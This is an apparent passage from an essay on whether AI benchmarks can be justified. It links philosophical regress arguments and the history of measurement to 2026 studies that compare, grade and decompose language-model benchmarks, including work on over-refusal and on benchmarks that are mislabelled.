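An ancient version of this argument appears in Sextus Empiricus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, which lists five "modes" that lead a sceptic to suspend judgement. Two are dispute and the fact that things appear differently to different observers. The other three are infinite regress, circular reasoning and "hypothesis", which means assuming something without proof. When someone says that a dispute can be decided, Sextus asks "by what is it to be decided", and argues that every answer leads to one of these three.

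Sextus objects most strongly to people who stop at an assumption. He argues that an opponent has an equal right to assume the opposite. Assuming something true instead of proving it makes it look suspect, and anything built on a false assumption is unsound. Someone who is allowed to make assumptions might as well assume the conclusion, so a meta-evaluator who may assume that needless refusals matter could instead assume that R is better.

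Scholars disagree about what the modes are meant to achieve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, the usual reading is that Sextus condemns all three forms of argument as bad, and that anyone who has only a bad argument for a claim should suspend judgement about it. Jonathan Barnes developed this reading most fully. The entry notes that Sextus never quite calls the arguments bad, and that a sceptic who avoids doctrines shouldn't hold one about arguments. It finds more promise in reading the modes as recipes for producing an opposing argument of equal strength.

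The difference matters for step 8. If undefended standards are worthless, the regress undermines every benchmark, including one that checks sums. If an undefended standard fails only when someone can argue equally well from the opposite one, the regress undermines fewer benchmarks. People seriously argue that needless refusals shouldn't count, but nobody argues that a wrong answer key is as good as a right one.

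### Starting from cases or from rules

Chisholm's *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982) gives the modern version of the problem. Someone sorting good apples from bad ones already knows how to recognise a bad apple, but sorting good beliefs from bad ones requires a method that one knows is good. The obvious test is whether the method picks out the good beliefs, which requires already knowing which beliefs are good.

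Chisholm separates the question of what we know from the question of how we decide whether we know something. The sceptic says that each has to be answered before the other, so neither can be answered. A *methodist*, in Chisholm's sense, starts with a rule and uses it to sort the cases. John Locke, for example, required that knowledge come from sense experience. A *particularist* starts with clear cases and works out the rules from them. G. E. Moore, for instance, held up a hand and said that any theory that implies we can't know it is a hand must be wrong.

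A methodist about benchmarks would draw up rules for a good benchmark and then trust the rankings of any benchmark that followed them. A particularist would start with systems whose order is obvious and reject any benchmark that ranked them wrongly. Chisholm prefers particularism because a methodist's rule is sweeping but arbitrary, and can reject real knowledge along with error. Hume, for example, applied Locke's empiricist rule so strictly that it left almost nothing to know except present sensations.

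Most buyers would agree that filter A from earlier in the report is better than one that blocks every prompt, and that filter B is better than one that blocks nothing. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a wrongful block, the judgement about A requires 20*k* + 10 to be less than 900, so *k* must be below 44.5. The judgement about B requires 5*k* + 90 to be less than 100*k*, so *k* must be above about 0.95. These two judgements rule out extreme values of *k* without a theory of how bad each error is. But they don't settle which filter is better, because A is better when *k* is below about 5.3 and B is better when it is above, and both are possible in the remaining range.

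Some people will also reject the easy cases. A company whose chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent might set *k* at 1,000 and prefer to block everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* objects more generally that particularists start from an unsupported assumption and can't argue for it without giving up particularism. Chisholm admitted this, and defended particularism only as the best of several bad options, because it lets inquiry make progress.

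The sceptic is in no better position, though. To conclude that neither question has an answer, the sceptic must assume that neither can be answered independently of the other, which methodists and particularists deny. Similarly, someone who rejects every undefended standard for benchmarks is applying an undefended standard for judgements. This removes the sceptic's advantage but doesn't give the supporters of H a reason to accept R.

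Other philosophers start with both cases and rules and revise whichever fits worse until the whole is coherent, a method known as *reflective equilibrium*. A designer might replace a rule because it gives the top rank to the filter that blocks everything, and later use the improved rule to reconsider a doubtful case. Two designers who start from different values can still reach different conclusions.

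### The same circle in physics

Scientists face a similar circle, which philosophers call the *coordination problem*, whenever they measure something new. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal 2013) gives the example of mass. Physicists can test a theory of mass only if they have a reliable way to measure mass, but to know that a method is reliable, they need a theory of how mass relates to force and motion. Likewise, researchers need a theory of reasoning to tell whether a benchmark measures reasoning, and they need measurements of reasoning to test that theory.

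One proposed way to end the regress was to define a quantity by the procedure that measures it. The physicist Percy Bridgman suggested in 1927 that rulers and timed electromagnetic pulses strictly measure two different quantities, "length-1" and "length-2", though people may use one name while the results agree. If reasoning were defined as whatever a particular benchmark measured, that benchmark could never mismeasure it. Two benchmarks that ranked models in opposite orders would be measuring different things, and a buyer could not learn from them which model reasons better.

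Another proposal was to stop the regress with a convention. Hans Reichenbach held that nobody can verify that a measuring rod keeps its length when moved, because an undetectable force might stretch everything equally. Scientists therefore adopt constant length as a convention. This is Sextus's mode of hypothesis, and it makes the choice of convention look more arbitrary than it is in practice, because scientists replace measurement standards for empirical reasons. The designers of Coordinated Universal Time, for instance, made it compatible with earlier astronomical timescales while greatly reducing the uncertainty.

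More recent philosophers, such as Hasok Chang and Bas van Fraassen, accept the circularity but deny that it is vicious. Theory and instruments can correct each other, as they did in the history of the thermometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on measurement explains that, on this view, the process looks unjustified only to people who insist on starting without presuppositions. Tal doubts that the same process will work for questionnaires about well-being, because ethical considerations help determine what those questionnaires should measure. The same doubt applies equally to a benchmark of harmlessness.

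The sociologist Harry Collins found a version of the circle in laboratory science and named it the *experimenters' regress*. Early in the search for gravitational waves, ripples in space-time predicted by Einstein's theory, the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them. Other teams looked and found nothing. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018) argues that these failures couldn't settle the question by themselves. Delicate experiments take skill that nobody can write down in full, so the only reliable sign that a team has done one properly is that it gets the right result. But the physicists disagreed about whether the right result was detecting waves or finding nothing.

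Physicists can try to break the circle by calibrating an instrument, feeding it a known signal to see whether it responds. Critics calibrated detectors like Weber's with electrostatic pulses. Collins argues that Weber could have held out longer by denying that such pulses are a fair substitute for gravitational waves. According to *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, physicists agreed by 1975 that Weber's claim was unsubstantiated. In Collins's view, this took both negative results and determined efforts by certain scientists to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

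Allan Franklin objects, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that the gravitational-wave case is not typical of experiments in physics. He also cites one of Collins's own cases against the wider argument. A scientist named Harrison had trouble replicating a laser, but Collins wrote that there was never any doubt about when a laser was working. The experimenters' regress therefore arises only when people really disagree about what counts as success, just as the sceptic's argument works only when people seriously defend two different standards.

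On 14 September 2015 a much more sensitive detector registered gravitational waves. It could record changes of a ten-thousandth of a proton's diameter in an arm four kilometres long. Collins had watched about half a dozen earlier claims collapse, but this one convinced him within days. As a sociologist, he still wants to explain the agreement without appealing to the truth of the result. But he observes that physicists can now judge an experiment's competence by its outcome, because the outcome is no longer in dispute.

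If a new reasoning benchmark gives a low score to a model that everyone thought was strong, either the benchmark is bad or the model is weaker than they believed. Designers who always blame the benchmark will never discover that they were wrong about the model.

### Which disputes the regress reaches

The sceptic's argument begins with two benchmarks that have different standards and no mistakes. In many disputes about benchmarks, however, both sides agree on what the test should do and argue only about flaws in its execution, such as leaked answers, wrong labels and noise.

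Suppose two models score 62% and 60% on 500 questions. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about three percentage points, so the order may well be luck. With 20,000 questions, the standard error would be about half a point, and the same gap would be convincing. Now suppose a model scores 90% on questions that have been online for years and 70% on new ones of the same kind. The obvious explanation is that the model saw the old answers in training. The new questions might instead be harder, which a tester can check by giving both sets to models trained before the old questions went online.

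Even these disputes could go on for ever, since someone can always ask for another check, but an endless series is a problem only if each step depends on the next. If it is true that snow is white, then it is true that it is true, and so on without end, yet nobody needs to finish the series to know the colour of snow. Chisholm quotes Spinoza's remark that to know, "there is no need to know that we know". A tester who finds that an answer key gives 7 × 8 as 54 can correct it without first proving that their own arithmetic is reliable.

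Without a limit, this reply makes it too easy to certify anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, if people allow a source to give knowledge before anyone knows it is reliable, they also allow it to be used to confirm its own reliability. A language model that grades 1,000 answers, and then checks those grades by the same rule, will confirm all 1,000 even if the rule is wrong. The tester who corrected the answer key could stop because no one had a serious reason for doubt, but when someone does have such a reason, testers need a check whose errors have a different cause.

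In other disputes, people disagree about what the construct is. For example, one designer thinks reasoning includes common sense, while another tests only formal proofs. Each can reject evidence from the other's test as being about something else, so the regress arises here too. But it may end early if only one definition helps researchers predict which tasks a model will fail, since both designers may accept that as a reason to prefer that definition. They can still disagree if the word they are defining is one of praise, such as "intelligent", because better predictions don't show which abilities deserve the praise.

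The regress is most serious in disputes about what matters. The supporters of H and R can agree on every transcript, every label and the consequences of every refusal, and still disagree about whether a chatbot should lose marks for turning a user away. A further evaluation helps only if it is based on something they both accept. For example, they might both want the chatbot to prevent as many injuries as possible, and then discover that users who are refused medical information come to harm. Their apparent dispute about values would then have been partly about facts. If they share no such aim, step 8 is right about them, although a third person who has a view about refusals can still reasonably choose between H and R.

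The regress argument shows that a judge can't persuade people who share none of the judge's relevant standards. It doesn't show that judging benchmarks is pointless, because most disputes about leaked answers and wrong labels are between people who share a relevant standard.

### Does the series get cheaper or more certain?

The philosopher Michael Scriven coined the word "meta-evaluation" in the 1960s, when the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, asked for help because it had commissioned evaluations of several housing projects and couldn't compare them. Scriven's *Meta-Evaluation Revisited* (2009) argues that meta-evaluators need meta-evaluators of their own, but that no infinite regress follows, because money runs out and because the evaluator and meta-evaluator also evaluate each other.

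In Scriven's example, a program costs $100,000, its evaluation $10,000 and the meta-evaluation $1,000, and the person who checks the meta-evaluation gets a good dinner. If each level costs a tenth of the one below, even an endless series of evaluations would add only about $11,111 to the cost of the program. This answers the practical worry that checking would use up the whole budget.

Doubt sometimes shrinks at the same rate, but it doesn't have to. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 labels are wrong, and each reviewer corrects 80% of the mistakes that remain. Three reviews will leave 20 mistakes, then 4, then on average fewer than one. But suppose 30 of the 100 mistakes come from a belief that all the reviewers share, such as that a disclaimer makes medical advice safe. If each reviewer corrects 80% of only the other mistakes, the three reviews will leave 44, then about 33, then about 31.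 More reviews by people who share the belief won't bring the total below 30.

Doubt about values need not shrink with the budget. Whether a needless refusal should count is as open to dispute in a $1,000 review as in a $10,000 evaluation. A cheap review can even raise a doubt that matters more than everything in the original evaluation. Scriven tells meta-evaluators to examine basic assumptions before details, and gives the example of a US Defense Department evaluation of how its forces conducted an invasion. A meta-evaluator should expect that evaluation to address whether the forces should have been there at all, or to justify leaving the question out.

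Mutual checking is a better answer to the regress than cost, at least for errors that each side can recognise once someone points them out. Scriven recommends sending a draft meta-evaluation to the evaluator, who can correct the original report or show that a criticism is mistaken, as long as the meta-evaluator's final version reaches the client intact. Because the evaluator and the meta-evaluator can both look at the data, they avoid the circular reasoning of two people who rely only on each other's approval.

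Scriven also recommends choosing a "smart enemy" or a tough rival as meta-evaluator rather than a friend, partly because such a person is likely to have different basic assumptions. This is good advice for finding hidden value assumptions, though it makes agreement about them less likely. A checklist makes two reviewers more likely to agree, but Scriven accepts Jane Davidson's point that their work then depends on the checklist being valid, and that they may apply it as a ritual.

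### Ranking the models that write benchmarks

AI researchers have built evaluations at some of these levels. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) ranks language models by how well they write benchmarks. An unrelated *BenchBench*, by Perlitz and colleagues, compares existing benchmarks with one another.

Zheng and colleagues began with four existing benchmarks, on computer science, mathematics, medicine and understanding other people's minds. They summarised each as a "domain card" that listed its topics, terms and constraints, then asked models to write new questions from the cards in set proportions of topic, format and difficulty. The models wrote 16,669 questions across nine versions of the task, including Chinese and illustrated ones. A panel of at least ten models tried to answer them. Zheng and colleagues then removed about 11% of the questions as broken, using automatic checks,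 the panel's answers and a model that looked for ambiguity and wrong answer keys. Programs graded most answers to the remaining questions, and another language model graded the roughly 22% that had no mechanical test.

The table shows two of the measures for the six models that wrote questions for every version. *Discrimination* is the correlation between answering one question correctly and doing well on the others, so a high value means the questions separate strong models from weak ones.

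| Benchmark author | Broken questions | Mean discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next | 14.1% | 0.189 |

Skill at answering questions correlated only moderately with skill at writing them, with a rank correlation of 0.37. Zheng and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.62 between broken questions and discrimination, and suggest that many benchmarks that look hard are actually ambiguous. The −0.62 can be reproduced from the table's six rows, but six are too few to rule out chance, and the correlation weakens to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini. This is a dispute about how the study was carried out, and testing more models would help settle it.

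The choice of measures is harder to defend by testing. A regulator might insist on including a question that every model on the market answers safely, even though it doesn't help the benchmark distinguish between models. Zheng and colleagues also check whether the new benchmarks rank the answering models in the same order as a reference ranking, taken either from the original benchmarks or from the pooled results. They treat this as a sanity check, and a very different order is a warning sign. But a new benchmark that corrected a mistake in the old ones would also look worse on this check, which is another instance of the experimenters' regress.

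Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting several measures instead of a single score, and the table shows why. GPT-5 mini is best on both measures, so it comes first however they are weighted. Second place depends on the weighting, because Llama 4 Maverick's questions discriminate better than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but more than twice as many are broken. Gemini comes second if each extra percentage point of broken questions counts for more than about 0.006 of discrimination, and otherwise Llama does.

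Another project, BenchBenchBench, audits rankings of this kind. An auditor can recompute correlations, look for biased graders and ask for a larger panel. To decide between Gemini and Llama, the auditor would also have to say how many broken questions are acceptable in a benchmark that separates models better. The answer depends on whether the benchmark's users have the resources to check its questions by hand.

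## Judging benchmarks by how well they agree with one another

The regress argument treats justification as a line in which each standard rests on the one before it. In the theory of knowledge, coherentists compare justification to a crossword. An entry is credible because it fits its clue and the entries that cross it, and a solver can correct early guesses without being certain of any of them. If coherentists are right, benchmarks could correct one another even though none is beyond doubt.

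### Building a thermometer without a thermometer

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists did this with heat. People first judged heat by touch, which is unreliable, since lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. But touch was good enough to show that liquid in a glass tube rises as it gets hotter. Early instruments of this kind, called *thermoscopes*, had no numbers and showed only which of two things was hotter. Once people had seen that thermoscopes agreed with touch in clear cases, they trusted them over touch in unclear ones.

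A numerical temperature scale needs fixed points, meaning events that always happen at the same temperature. Early proposals included melting butter and the heat of human blood. Boiling water was better, but its temperature also varied. In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc removed the dissolved air from water and then heated it to 112°C without it boiling. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead, which had a much steadier temperature.

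Makers then divided the tube evenly between the freezing and boiling points, which assumes that the liquid expands evenly. But when a mercury thermometer showed 50°, an alcohol one showed about 44° and a water one about 26°. Finding out which liquid expands evenly seemed to require a thermometer that was already correct, which is the coordination problem again.

In the 1840s Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without needing one already known to be correct. If a type of thermometer is correct, all thermometers of that type must show the same temperature in the same bath. Regnault called this *comparability*. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures, where instruments made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so Regnault used air thermometers. Comparability can rule out a type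 of thermometer but can't prove one right, because instruments that all err in the same way will also agree.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule measured how gases cool when forced through a porous plug, and used the results to estimate how far an air thermometer departs from the new definition. They took these measurements with ordinary thermometers, so the correction itself relied on the older instruments. Chang calls this kind of repeated correction *epistemic iteration*.

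This circularity can be harmless. Suppose a thermometer shows 200° and, according to theory, reads too high by 0.5% of the true temperature. A physicist doesn't yet know the true temperature, so she subtracts 0.5% of 200 and gets 199°. She then subtracts 0.5% of 199 from the original reading and gets 199.005°. Each round makes the remaining error about 200 times smaller, so another round changes the answer by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. But if the theory has the percentage wrong, the answers still converge, but on the wrong temperature.

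### A network of expected relations

Psychologists can't observe anxiety directly to check a questionnaire about it. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed checking a test against a *nomological network*, a set of laws that link the construct it measures to other constructs and to things people can observe. A theory might predict, for example, that anxious people do worse on hard tasks under pressure and calm down after a sedative. If people with high scores behave this way, the result supports both the questionnaire and the theory. If they don't, the questionnaire may be bad, the theory may be false, or the experiment may have been a poor test. The more links the network has, the harder it is to explain away every failure.

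In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a table that applies part of this idea. Researchers measure several traits by several methods and list the correlation between every pair of measurements. Measurements of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ (*convergent validity*), and they should agree more than measurements of different traits do (*discriminant validity*).

Suppose researchers test many models on reasoning and on refusal of harmful requests, using both multiple-choice and free-answer versions of each test. Suppose also that the models' scores differ for three independent reasons: the ability being tested, skill with the format, and luck. The correlation between two tests is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from sources the tests have in common.

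| Pair of tests | Ability 50%, format 30%, luck 20% | Ability 20%, format 60%, luck 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same ability, same format | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Same ability, different formats | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Different abilities, same format | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Different abilities, different formats | 0 | 0 |

A designer who compares a new multiple-choice reasoning test only with another of the same kind will find a correlation of 0.8 in either case. The tests in the last column mostly measure skill with the format, which is visible only in the middle rows.

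Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They grouped the benchmarks by what the designers said they measured, set aside eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly, so one label can cover several qualities. Knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as the benchmarks within each group agreed with one another, so different labels can also refer to much the same quality.

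When Desai and colleagues distinguished three formats, a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks that use a language model as grader and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. These results resemble the last column of the invented table.

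They also found that BBQ, a test of social bias, seems to be mislabeled. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

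However, the correlation depends on which models the researchers compare. If every model reasoned well enough to answer the question about Maria and John, the remaining errors might mostly reflect bias, and BBQ would become a better test of bias without anyone changing it.

Disagreement can also support a benchmark. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless ones. Designers introduced over-refusal benchmarks because they expected the older tests to miss excessive caution, so this negative correlation is what we would expect from Cronbach and Meehl's network.

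Even a weak correlation does not prove poor design. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not correlate with one another. In AI, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 language models that grade other models' answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, but nineteenth on JudgeBench, which measures whether a grader recognises correct answers. Minimax M2.7 rose from sixteenth on MT-Bench to fifth on JudgeBench. The rankings differ partly because the graders' MT-Bench scores are close together, so small differences can move a model several places. But a grader can also match people's preferences well while being poor at recognising correct answers.

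### Rankings that outlast scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that a benchmark's ranking of models can be trustworthy even if its scores are not.

The best evidence comes from ImageNet. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. In 2024 Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt introduced ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but with different categories, and with labels taken from noisy web captions instead of human annotators. When they trained the best-known network designs on it from scratch,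 the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

ImageNet's many dog breeds and doubtful labels therefore don't explain why one of these designs beat another. But the agreement concerns only accuracy at classifying images, and a model doesn't score higher on either dataset for using less data.

In these experiments, each model was trained on the benchmark's own training data before taking the test. Language models now differ widely in their prior training, and some have been trained on tasks much like those in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argued that these differences may explain why one family of models seems better than another. Their remedy, now known as *train-before-test*, is to train every model on the same relevant examples before testing it.

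Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 separately trained models. They measured agreement by *Kendall's τ*, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The extra training raised the average τ between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks ordered about 88% of model pairs the same way on average, up from about 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

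Zhang and colleagues also looked for common factors behind the scores. A single factor accounted for 70% of the variation before the extra training and 86% after it. They say this factor reflects a model's "potential".

The improvement is large, but part of it comes from testing a model's potential instead of its current performance. A hospital that will use a model as is needs to know how it performs now, while a company that plans to train it further has more reason to ask about its potential. Zhang and colleagues accept that the two kinds of test serve different purposes.

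The choice of models and benchmarks probably also increased the agreement. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the common factor rose with the computing power used to train them. Benchmark rankings can easily agree when they compare a very large model with a tiny one, so this agreement would be less useful to a buyer choosing among models of similar size. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies in training, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models.

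Evaluators who prepare models before testing them must also choose the training data, and that choice can change the scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained the same mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They therefore developed a method that needs only one example with a known answer. The model first trains on that example, then answers each benchmark question several times and is rewarded for giving its own most common answer. With this method, changing the example changed the results by less than one point.

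Wang and Heckel compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other developers had trained further to improve its reasoning. Those versions had led the original by 27 points on average, but the lead almost disappeared when every model got the same preparation before the test. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported progress came from familiarity with the task. The versions that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, still kept an advantage.

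The original model may instead have learned to reason better during the preparation. Wang and Heckel showed that it did about as well on questions held back from the preparation as on those it had practised, which counts against memorisation. But we can't tell from the score alone whether the model had lacked familiarity or skill, just as we couldn't with a student who catches up after a month of practice.

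### Three grades for a benchmark

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark^2*, turned agreement into a grade. They used 11 models from four families to assess 15 benchmarks on three measures, each of which rewards a different property:

- **Consistency** is the average Kendall's τ between a benchmark's ranking and those of other benchmarks in the same field.
- **Discriminability** is the spread of the scores divided by their average, multiplied by the square root of the share of model pairs that differ by more than two points.
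- **Alignment** is e^(−12*r*), where *r* is how often a smaller model answers a question correctly and a larger one from the same family gets it wrong.

The overall grade weights alignment at 40% and the other two at 30% each, with consistency first rescaled to between 0 and 1. The table shows six of the 15 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Consistency | Discriminability | Alignment | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
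| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| OmniMath (olympiad mathematics) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| SIQA (social common sense) | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

AIME 2024 has the best overall grade of the 15 benchmarks and the worst consistency. If consistency counted for about half of the grade and the other two measures kept their relative weights, OmniMath would overtake it. Qian and colleagues give reasons for their weights, such as that alignment examines individual questions, but those reasons don't explain why a weight should be 40% rather than 20%.

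The other two measures also contain assumptions. A spread of 15 points contributes 0.5 to discriminability if the average score is 30, but only 0.2 if it is 75, so harder tests rate higher for the same spread. Safety questions that every model passes add nothing to a benchmark's rating on this measure or on the discrimination measure that Zheng and colleagues used.

Alignment assumes that a larger model should do better on every question. This is usually reasonable for mathematics, but it would have counted against TruthfulQA, on which the largest models originally tested were generally the least truthful. Alignment may also depend on the answer format. If two models guess at random on a question with four options, the smaller one is right and the larger one wrong 19% of the time. On AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, this happens only 0.1% of the time.

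Qian and colleagues also used discriminability and alignment to pick the most useful questions. A selection of about 35% ranked the models almost as the full benchmarks did (τ = 0.93), but a random selection did nearly as well (τ = 0.91). Their method did make rankings more stable across different samples of questions, raising the average τ between samples from 0.59 to 0.69.

One paper acknowledges that judging benchmarks by other benchmarks "raises circularity concerns". To address this, it compares each benchmark with several widely used ones and includes two measures that don't depend on other benchmarks. Using several benchmarks helps if they have different faults, but choosing popular ones doesn't help, because researchers may use them for the same mistaken reason.

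### Separating the abilities in one score

Agreement between two tests can be misleading if both depend on the same irrelevant factor. Suppose scores on a poetry test and an arithmetic test each correlate at 0.9 with a model's size and have nothing else in common. The scores will still correlate at 0.81 with each other, and an analyst might mistake size for a general ability behind both.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, combines two existing approaches to address a gap in each. Social scientists use *latent factor models*, which explain scores by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error but ignore model size. Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict scores from model size but leave out measurement error. In the resulting *structured capabilities model*, model size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with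 some error.

The new model removed a dominant factor from the Open LLM Leaderboard results that seemed to represent the size of the language models. It fitted the data better than a latent factor model after Kearns adjusted for complexity, and it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than the scaling-law approach. The prediction result is more persuasive than the fit, because an analyst can nearly always find hidden factors that fit old scores, but wrong factors are less likely to predict new ones.

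Other researchers separate abilities question by question. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the US research institute Ai2, extends item response theory to several abilities at once. Ai2 fitted it to 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what any benchmark was supposed to measure. Ai2 found two main dimensions, which it identified as general reasoning and safety.

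Most benchmarks matched their labels. BBQ again did not, correlating at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. Ai2 and Desai and colleagues reached this result by different statistical methods, so an error in either analysis is a less likely explanation. Ai2 also found that parts of the same benchmark can measure different things. In WildJailbreak, scores on 2,000 harmful prompts mostly reflected safety, while scores on 250 harmless ones, included to catch needless refusals, reflected reasoning more than safety.

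BenchMIRT predicted whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly with 79% accuracy, compared with 70% for a method based on the model's average score on the benchmark. But its dimensions depend on the benchmarks Ai2 chose, which included ten from its own safety suite and six that tested reasoning. Ai2 says a different mix could produce different dimensions. It also warns that someone could use BenchMIRT to find and remove the most revealing safety questions, leaving a test that an unsafe model could pass.

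### Agreement about the wrong thing

Suppose a good assistant needs two independent qualities in equal measure, accuracy and tact, and every existing benchmark tests only accuracy. These benchmarks might correlate at 0.9 with one another but would correlate at only about 0.67 with overall quality. A new benchmark that tested both qualities equally well, with the same amount of random error, would correlate at about 0.64 with the old ones. Ranking the benchmarks by agreement would therefore put the new one last, even though it is the only one that tests both qualities.

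Researchers can look for such omissions by adding different kinds of test, as Campbell and Fiske recommended. But the same practical limits often apply to all the tests. Desai and colleagues, for instance, left out benchmarks that needed human graders, non-Latin characters or more than one exchange with the user. Their comparison can't show whether the remaining benchmarks all miss something that appears only in a long conversation.

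Which benchmark looks like the outlier can also depend on the mix of benchmarks. Suppose nine safety benchmarks count only harmful answers and a tenth counts needless refusals. If the nine have correlations of 0.7 with one another and −0.6 with the tenth, each of the nine has an average correlation of about 0.56 with the rest, and the tenth has −0.6. If designers had instead built nine benchmarks of needless refusals and one of harmful answers, with the same correlations, the harmful-answer benchmark would look like the outlier, because the average depends on which kind designers have built more often.

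A coherentist can reply that agreement doesn't mean a majority vote. Regnault chose air, but not because most thermometers contained it. A good network includes the expectation that caution and helpfulness will sometimes conflict, so the negative correlation supports both kinds of benchmark. This reply gives a reason not to dismiss the tenth benchmark as faulty, but it doesn't give a company a way to choose between a cautious chatbot and a helpful one.

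Correlations can't show which end of a scale is good. If someone reversed the scoring of every safety benchmark, so that models earned points for helping criminals, every correlation between the benchmarks would stay the same. WMDP, one of the benchmarks in Ai2's study, tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security, and gives a model a better score for not having it. Its correlation with reasoning was −0.89. If its designers had given points for the knowledge instead, the correlation would have been +0.89 and the analysis would have been just as good. They reversed the scoring because they thought models should not help people build weapons, a judgment they could not have drawn from correlations.

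### The evaluation trap

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that benchmarks can also change how researchers define the ability being measured. Designers build a theory of the ability into a test. Developers then make systems that do well on it, other people take high scores as proof of the ability, and eventually researchers come to define the ability as whatever the test detects. This differs from Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops tracking a fixed target once people aim at the measure, because here researchers redefine the target to fit the measure. If new designers share the revised definition, their benchmarks will agree with the old ones, but the agreement will be poor evidence that either measures the original ability.

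Kalaitzidis proposes a four-step audit:

1. State the ability that someone claims a system has or will have.
2. Identify the theories of that ability on which the claim relies.
3. Work out what those theories require of the system and its surroundings.
4. Check whether the benchmark can distinguish a system that meets those requirements from one that gets the same score in another way.

A benchmark fails if a system could pass it without the ability it is meant to measure, or if it can't identify a system that has that ability. For example, a filter test that counts only the items a filter wrongly lets through fails, because a filter that blocks everything would pass it. Finding this fault doesn't require comparing benchmarks, and even a hundred benchmarks that shared it would all fail.

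Kalaitzidis's main example is a proposal for "autonomous learning" by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik. They want AI systems to keep learning from the world without people managing the process. Their design has one part that learns by observing, one that learns by acting, and one that decides when to use each. They suggest comparing how many attempts such a system and a human need to learn a new task, and measuring how many hours of speech the system needs to reach a child's level of language.

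The proposal draws on cybernetics, a tradition that treats learning as correcting errors through live feedback from the surroundings. A system that had practised on enough similar tasks might match the human's number of attempts without learning in this way. Kalaitzidis suggests interrupting the feedback during the test to see whether the system learns less well. Another tradition treats competence as something a person has in a particular setting, so testers should also change the task, the surroundings and the social situation in ways the system couldn't have been trained for. Open-world video games might allow both kinds of test, though Kalaitzidis warns that developers could optimise for the games too.

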